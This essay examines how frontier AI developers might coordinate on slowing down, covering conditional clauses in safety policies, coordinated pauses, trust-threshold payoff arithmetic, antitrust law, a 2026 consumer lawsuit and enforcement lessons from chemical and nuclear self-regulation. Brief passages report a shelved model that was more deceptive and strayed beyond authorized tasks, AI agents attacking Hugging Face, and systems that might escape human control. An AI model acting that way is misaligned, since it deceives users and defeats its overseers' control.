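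A bad test result can also trigger a pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify the others, which would then pause related work too. The developer wouldn't fall behind by reporting a danger, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for one. But its rivals would have to stop because of a model they didn't build, and a rival about to take the lead would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

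### The clauses about competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on catastrophic risks, and parts of each policy depend on what competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

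In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some precautions to the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less if only some companies adopt them. Whether it adopts them itself may depend on whether others do.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its earlier policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet those requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with two lists: plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

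Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, cites "a collective action problem" as a reason not to pause alone. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In remarks to *Time* magazine that appear in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan more bluntly questioned the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

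Anthropic retained some promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines by its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
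| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

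None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. A collective action problem is most likely in such a race. Anthropic clarified in April that it would still "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table, but it doesn't promise to.

The second promise is also fragile because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor, and a company can be fairly sure about each one without being sure about all of them together. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

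#### Whether the threshold has been met

These promises may already matter. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In July, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

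On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the second statement on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had met the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned against that view.

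If a highly capable model is imminent, the first condition of the first promise is met. The second almost certainly isn't, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no other developer is close to having one. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### Do conditional clauses protect standards or lower them?

If a company makes an unconditional promise that it would abandon under pressure, it misleads its rivals. They learn more from a narrower promise that it will keep. A company can also use conditional clauses to reward careful rivals. Under Anthropic's recommendations, for example, developers that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to guard against one another stealing their models. Good security is expensive, so this would raise *a*, the value of being careful together.

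The opposite worry is that standards will fall together. If every developer may lower its standards to just above those of the weakest, one careless company sets the level for all of them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a similar outcome. A company that wants to relax its own standards also has a reason to interpret its rivals' conduct uncharitably.

OpenAI's condition that a change mustn't add much to the overall risk is a partial safeguard that works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model gains little from a second one. But two systems that might each escape human control are separate dangers. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the fact that a rival is already building such a system is a poor reason to build another.

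A company's default when the evidence is unclear may matter even more. OpenAI's clause keeps the company's safeguards in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Developers seldom have good evidence about one another, so a clause like OpenAI's will usually bind a company, while one like Anthropic's will usually leave it free to proceed.

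Many of Anthropic's critics objected more to the loss of the old policy than to the new one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. They conceded, however, that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

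A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that employees had told them the policy might change as the company learned more, which is "drastically different" from saying it depended on competitors.

The commenter's point matters beyond Anthropic's reputation, because rivals, employees and governments used the old promise to judge how Anthropic would behave. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Anyone estimating p for a frontier developer now has to allow for the chance that the developer will rewrite its policy first. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

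### From the June call to the September essay

After saying that it couldn't hold back alone, Anthropic began to argue that companies should be able to do so together. In June 2026 it called for the option of a coordinated pause, but the call was not binding.

The next month, employees across the industry made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By July 29 it had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and Kaplan at Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

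The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, and none of them promised to do anything. Even so, the statement may have changed beliefs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Hunters in a stag hunt need this because each will stay only if he expects the other to stay. A public list of signatures from rival companies creates common knowledge better than widespread private doubts do. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

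In his September essay, Amodei went from asking for tools to proposing a plan. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about controlling advanced AI from the models that existed then. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn plenty from the models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

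The plan has three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. This step bound nobody.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This step bound nobody either.

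Only the first step was a promise, and it was unilateral. It made Anthropic easier to check but did not slow it down. Amodei could have turned the second step into a threshold promise, for instance by offering to accept a specific limit as soon as OpenAI and Google did. That offer would not have restricted Anthropic unless they agreed, and it would have put pressure on them to answer. But he wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

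Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon endorsed the idea of pacing. An endorsement is weaker than any of the three kinds of promise because it doesn't commit a company to anything. A company can agree that the industry should slow down, speed up the next day, and still say it is waiting for the others to slow down.

### What the companies did next

The first test of developers' conduct came at OpenAI. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

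The decision is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, which rivals want to know. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up an advantage for safety. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and another accident after the Hugging Face breach could have been very damaging, so holding the model back may have been OpenAI's best choice whatever its rivals did. In terms of the payoffs, c was probably below a for this model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

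Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic by noting that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing for investors as saying that it would accept embedded evaluators but wouldn't otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry did. He also took its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. In November, ABC News reported that Anthropic's progress was speeding up (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

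#### The second essay

On November 30, Anthropic went further than that filing had suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

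He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied" by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

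Anthropic's six-week delay was a real but modest unilateral step. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. But the delay applies to only one stage of one model, and Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models.

The proposed speed limit shows how much depends on rivals. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

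Suppose a company would otherwise start using a new model for its research every 180 days. If the wait simply added to that time, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the older model. Still, the gap between 14 days and 60 is a rough sign of how much more restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise when its rivals are bound too.

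Anthropic had not added the delay or the wait to its formal policy by early December. Its policy page (2026), updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current. Amodei says the company hopes to formalize its first steps over time.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price change is weak evidence of how investors viewed it, and there had also been rumors that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But if investors and customers do reward restraint, being the only careful company is less of a disadvantage than Anthropic's policy assumes, and the case for unilateral promises is stronger.

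### Critics of the companies' case

Some critics think Anthropic is the wrong company to lead a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race.

A leader has a special interest in pacing, because if everyone slows down equally, the order stays the same. A laggard gets less from the same agreement. In the running example with c at 8, suppose a laggard values joint care at 9 points instead of 10 because it would be stuck in second place. Its trust threshold rises from 0.75 to 6/7, or about 0.86. Laggards would more easily accept an agreement that let them catch up to a common limit.

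Other critics reject the strategy that has kept Anthropic at the frontier. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a responsible company makes others copy its practices. One of his methods is to ask new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This would give careful developers an advantage in hiring. But rivals can easily copy a popular practice, and recruits are less likely to reward one that slows down their own work.

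Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but objects that a company at the front also draws others into racing on capabilities. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad exchange. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still raise standards, though with less influence. They therefore disagree about how much Anthropic's example improves safety elsewhere and how much it speeds up the field, and nobody has measured either. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds better AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

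#### "Free to slow down"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the calls for pacing by arguing that the companies are already free to slow down. If they believe what they say, he argued, they can do so without a new law or anyone's permission.

He is right that nobody forces a company to train its next model, but being free to cooperate doesn't make cooperation rational. With the original payoffs, a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first, because racing leaves it better off whatever its rival does. It is no more hypocritical than a factory owner who wants a law against dumping waste in the river but keeps the factory open.

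Sacks has a stronger case if c is 8. The companies are then in a stag hunt, and each should slow down if it is more than 75% sure the others will too. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX have all spoken in favor of pacing, but each company has to trust three others. If one defector would spoil the benefit, a company that was 90% sure of each rival independently would be only 73% sure of all three, just below the threshold. Public endorsements alone hardly justify even 90% confidence in each rival.

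His reply also applies better to small steps than to large ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay, and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, show that companies can exercise some restraint without a law. They could probably do more, and it's fair to press them on how much. But a company would risk far more by being the first to adopt an 80-day wait or a long pause.

It would help most if AI companies were free to slow down together. A company can delay its own model whenever it likes, but it can't as easily ask its closest competitors to delay theirs, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

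## Competition law and agreements between rivals

Competition law is designed to keep companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Companies could escape a price war by making a binding agreement to keep prices high, but their customers would pay more. Courts therefore refuse to enforce such agreements, and they punish the companies that make them. The US Justice Department offers immunity to the first cartel member to confess, much as the prosecutor does with the two bank robbers.

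AI developers that want to be careful together have to solve a collective action problem similar to the one cartels face. Like cartels, they would talk to one another, exchange promises, check that everyone was keeping them and respond to cheating.

### Conduct that courts condemn and conduct that they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two main ways, as Felstead explains. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, so a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them or whether the agreement did any harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much each one helps competition against how much it harms it.

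It matters a great deal to a developer's lawyers which rule a court applies. The rule of reason lets a company justify an agreement with its rivals, while under the per se rule the only real question is whether the agreement existed.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases over illegal agreements between rivals, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. If an illegal agreement cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the subscribers would lose $120 million in total and could collect $360 million from the companies.

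### Sharing findings and setting standards

Sharing safety findings is the least risky kind of cooperation. Felstead thinks that exchanging incident reports or testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that a court would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. The danger is that the companies also reveal their commercial plans, because rivals that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. A rival learns nothing about prices from a warning about a jailbreak, but with access to an unreleased model it might learn when the model will go on sale and what it will be able to do.

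Common testing standards are also fairly safe. Industries often set technical standards, and a US statute directs courts to judge the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. It is riskier for companies to agree on what to do with the test results. If they all promise not to release a model that fails, they are jointly refusing to supply a product. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that such refusals are usually illegal per se, though the Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient toward professions, such as engineering, that regulate themselves.

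Some agreements would be hard to defend even with a good motive. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford the research behind them. They might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Felstead points out that courts could treat the first agreement as price fixing and the second as dividing a market.

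### Delaying a release and slowing development

A company that decides alone to delay its model breaks no competition law, because Section 1 requires an agreement. Companies that delay together do run a legal risk, which depends on how they arrange the delay. Felstead compares four versions of the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which, when one developer's model fails a test, the others also pause.

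| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High, because a court could treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | In between, because one company's failure still stops another's product |
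| A law requires the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and to start assisting it. The pledge falls partly under each of the first two rows. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, so assisting might create the agreement that Section 1 requires.

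An agreement to slow AI development in general looks most like a restriction on output. When oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises and buyers get less for their money. AI developers sell access to models that keep improving, so if they agree to improve them more slowly, subscribers get less for the same fee. A general slowdown also affects every future product of every company that joins, whereas delaying one model because of an identified danger at least has a specific purpose and an end.

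Developers would have some arguments for the rule of reason. The Supreme Court has said that judges may hold back from per se condemnation if they have little experience with a type of agreement, or if rivals must cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must when they agree on the rules of the game. Because no court has ruled on an AI pause, the first exception might apply. The second is harder to apply, since companies can build AI without agreeing to slow down.

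Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But unsafe engineering can also harm outsiders, such as people under a collapsing bridge, so this distinction may not do much to persuade a court.

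Felstead also points out that firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to last, but that these measures would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, in federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

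*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' endorsements were the acceptance, and the confirmation was a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that joint safety work with two of its rivals was already under way.

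The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that the government might need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they meant to go ahead anyway.

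This evidence seems thin. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike. Four executives endorsing the same idea goes a little beyond that, but none of them said how much his company would slow down, when it would start or who would check. The remark about working together is better evidence of contact between the companies, but the contact was about safety, and the remark doesn't mention slower progress.

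The plaintiffs also have to show harm, which may be hard because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Subscribers could answer that progress would have been even faster without an agreement, but that would be difficult to prove or disprove.

The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for a law or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which private promises replace each company's own responsibility. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind the calls for pacing, and says AI could "quickly spin out of human control" if self-interested agreements between the most powerful companies determine how safe it is.

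The companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared the next day. The case still seems to be at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. According to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. Employees of some leading developers often give this as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. In-house lawyers can now point to a case in which plaintiffs used a request for legal permission as evidence of guilt. If executives say less in public as a result, rivals will know less about one another's willingness to slow down.

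### Acting in parallel

Developers have several lawful ways to be careful at the same time, and the simplest is for each to decide on its own. Courts allow companies to watch their rivals and respond, so long as they don't agree on what to do. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model don't need an agreement, because each holds back only as long as it sees the other doing so. Anthropic's six-week training delay looks like a lawful independent decision, since the company chose it alone and didn't make it depend on anyone else.

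Conditional promises carry more legal risk. If one company announces that it will slow down if its rivals do, and the rivals reply that they will, a court could treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. A threshold promise, which takes effect once enough companies have signed, is practically a contract. Conditional promises are therefore the riskiest kind under Section 1, though they also do the most to solve a collective action problem.

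In comments to federal agencies on pricing software, state attorneys general distinguished parallel behavior from conduct that "crosses the line from tacit collusion to agreement", according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. But it is hard to tell in advance whether conduct crosses that line, and plaintiffs and juries will judge it afterward.

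### Guidance and clearance

The FTC and Justice Department issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In an April 2026 submission, the investment firm a16z (2026) complained that the agencies had not replaced them. It said the lack of guidance left even joint work on AI benchmarks uncertain, and that small companies suffered most because they can least afford a lawsuit.

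The old guidelines would have been of limited help to frontier developers. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, which would exclude an agreement among the leaders. Another covered joint research when at least three independent efforts could substitute for it, and an agreement that included every leading developer might leave fewer than three.

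In 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security, meaning that the agencies would promise not to challenge such work. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wanted the agencies to judge safety testing and standards under the rule of reason. AAI (2026), which supports stronger antitrust enforcement, urged the agencies to keep the main themes of the 2000 text. The state attorneys general opposed any automatic safe harbor for sharing information.

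Companies can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through its business review procedure. They have to ask before they act and give officials enough detail to judge the plan. The department may then reply that it doesn't currently intend to challenge it. That reply doesn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

Experts seem to prefer guidance from the agencies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists in November whether an agreement to slow down AI development needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned officials against weighing safety against lost competition at all, because the *Professional Engineers* ruling may forbid it and they would soon be asked to weigh every other social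 goal too. If that is right, the agencies can reassure companies about shared tests and research but can do little to protect an agreement to slow down.

### Exemptions and mandates

Congress has already given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If companies sign a contract for a joint venture, courts judge it under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses.

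The difference between single and triple damages could decide whether a developer joins an agreement. In the version of the running example where the trust threshold is 0.75 (a = 10, b = −4, c = 8, d = 2), suppose that joining brings a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over 5 points of harm. Triple damages would lower a careful developer's payoff by 1.5 points on average, whatever its rival did, and raise the threshold to about 0.94. Single damages would lower the payoff by 0.5 points on average and raise the threshold to about 0.81.

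The Act would probably cover shared testing methods, but it excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its products. Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, if the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review. A broader model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that warn each other about attacks. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models.

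Congress would have to pass a new exemption, and there is little sign that it would. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has held hearings on AI, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

A government mandate avoids the problem altogether. If a law told every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their rivals. The law would also lower c and d for any company that considered ignoring it. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that such a law was coming.

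Lawyers disagree about how much AI developers need an antitrust waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and research, which make up most of their joint work so far.

### The European Union

European law addresses limits on technical development more explicitly than the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". But it allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and real competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects on this basis. A deliberate slowdown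 is a poor fit for an exemption based on progress, though developers could argue that safer systems are a kind of progress. A 2021 precedent would count against them, because the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The EU has also gone further than the United States in imposing common duties on developers. Its AI Act requires all developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

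### Whether pacing protects profits

Many American officials suspect that AI companies' real aim is to protect themselves. The companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means trying to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in seeking more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

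The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose two developers each earn 20 points from customers. If they race, each spends 18 on its next model and keeps 2. If they agree to slow down, each spends 10 and keeps 10. These are the same values of d and a as in the running example, but here the whole gain comes from giving customers less. A cartel and a safety agreement can have identical payoffs, so we can't tell from the companies' eagerness to cooperate whether the public should want them to.

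Safety rules can also keep out newcomers. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts cited "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A company with a large legal staff can meet an expensive testing requirement more easily than a startup can. A slowdown would also let the leaders sell their current models for longer before having to replace them.

The reply is that competition serves buyers, but a disaster would harm many people who never bought anything. Suppose a slowdown deprives customers of improvements worth 30 points and lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. If the disaster would do 10,000 points of harm to the public, the slowdown prevents 400 points of expected harm, far more than customers lose. If it would do only 500, the slowdown prevents 20 points, and the public is worse off overall. Whether a slowdown is justified therefore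 depends on how dangerous AI is, which experts dispute and an antitrust court has no special ability to decide.

Wanting both regulation and an exemption isn't necessarily insincere either. A company that wanted only to protect its profits might prefer the exemption alone, while one that feared a disaster might want permission to act until the rules arrived. But a company seeking profit might also want both, if it could meet the rules and its rivals couldn't. An agreement is better judged by its terms than by the motives of the people who propose it. If it limits only specific dangers, doesn't cover prices or customers, expires on a fixed date and lets new companies join on equal terms, it will do little for the leading companies' profits. A plan that lets those companies decide when everyone may speed up again deserves more suspicion.

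## Enforcement by industry bodies and governments

A safety rule changes a developer's incentives only if breaking it is likely to bring a penalty. With the starting payoffs (a = 10, b = −4, c = 12, d = 2), a certain fine of 4 points lowers the trust threshold to 0.5. An inspector who catches half of careless developers can achieve the same result by fining each one caught 8 points. The expected fine is still 4 points, so c falls to 8 and d to −2.

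As with payments between rivals, an expected fine of f points gives a threshold of (6 − f)/4 when f is between 2 and 6. If inspectors miss most offenders, the expected fine is much smaller than the fine charged to those who are caught.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine | Expected fine | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 6.4 | None needed, since cooperation always pays |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
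| 25% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 | No level of trust is enough |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row suggests that enormous fines could make up for rare inspections, but this works only if developers can pay them. If a developer is worth 50 points and inspectors catch one careless developer in 20, the largest possible expected fine is 2.5 points, which leaves the threshold at about 0.88.

Fines also fail if they are small compared with the value of a lead. If c is 40, an expected fine of 4 points hardly matters. An expected fine of 10 points turns the situation into a game of Chicken. A developer then does better by being careful if its rival is careless (−4 rather than −8), but still does better by exploiting a careful rival (30 rather than 10). Exploiting a careful rival stops being advantageous only when the expected fine reaches 30 points. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the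 fine itself must be 60 points, which would bankrupt a company worth 50.

Unlike a fine, blocking a release takes away the prize. Suppose a developer ends up with −4 points when officials block its release, the same as if it had been the only careful developer. With c at 40, a developer then gains nothing by cutting corners against a careful rival if officials catch at least 68% of offenders, however little money the offenders have. But officials have to find the problem before the release, while a court can impose a fine years later.

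### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Companies can also police one another through an industry body, which usually knows more about the technology than a government does. Members have a reason to support the body if a scandal at one company would hurt them all. Askell and colleagues mention two American examples, one in chemicals and one in nuclear power, and note that people generally consider the nuclear one more successful.

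The chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the program had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program over about a decade. They found no evidence that the program had sped up its members' progress, and members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies.

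A simple comparison like this could make the program look worse than it was if the companies that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated the program's effect using outside pressures that made a company more likely to join, such as regulators' attention to its pollution. By their estimate, joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The estimate holds only if those outside pressures affected pollution only through membership, which nobody can fully check.

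One possible explanation is that membership protected careless companies. If belonging to a respected program is worth 3 points to every member, careful or not, all four payoffs rise by 3 and cutting corners remains as tempting as before. A careless company may even gain more than a careful one, because it has more criticism to deflect. The association began to require outside certification only after the period the two studies cover.

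Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO also has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can fine or close plants. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be why INPO has done better, and they cite King and Lenox for the view that self-regulation may need meaningful sanctions.

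For example, INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not act on its advice until the regulator stepped in. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badly the company had responded to its earlier warnings, and the top executives soon left.

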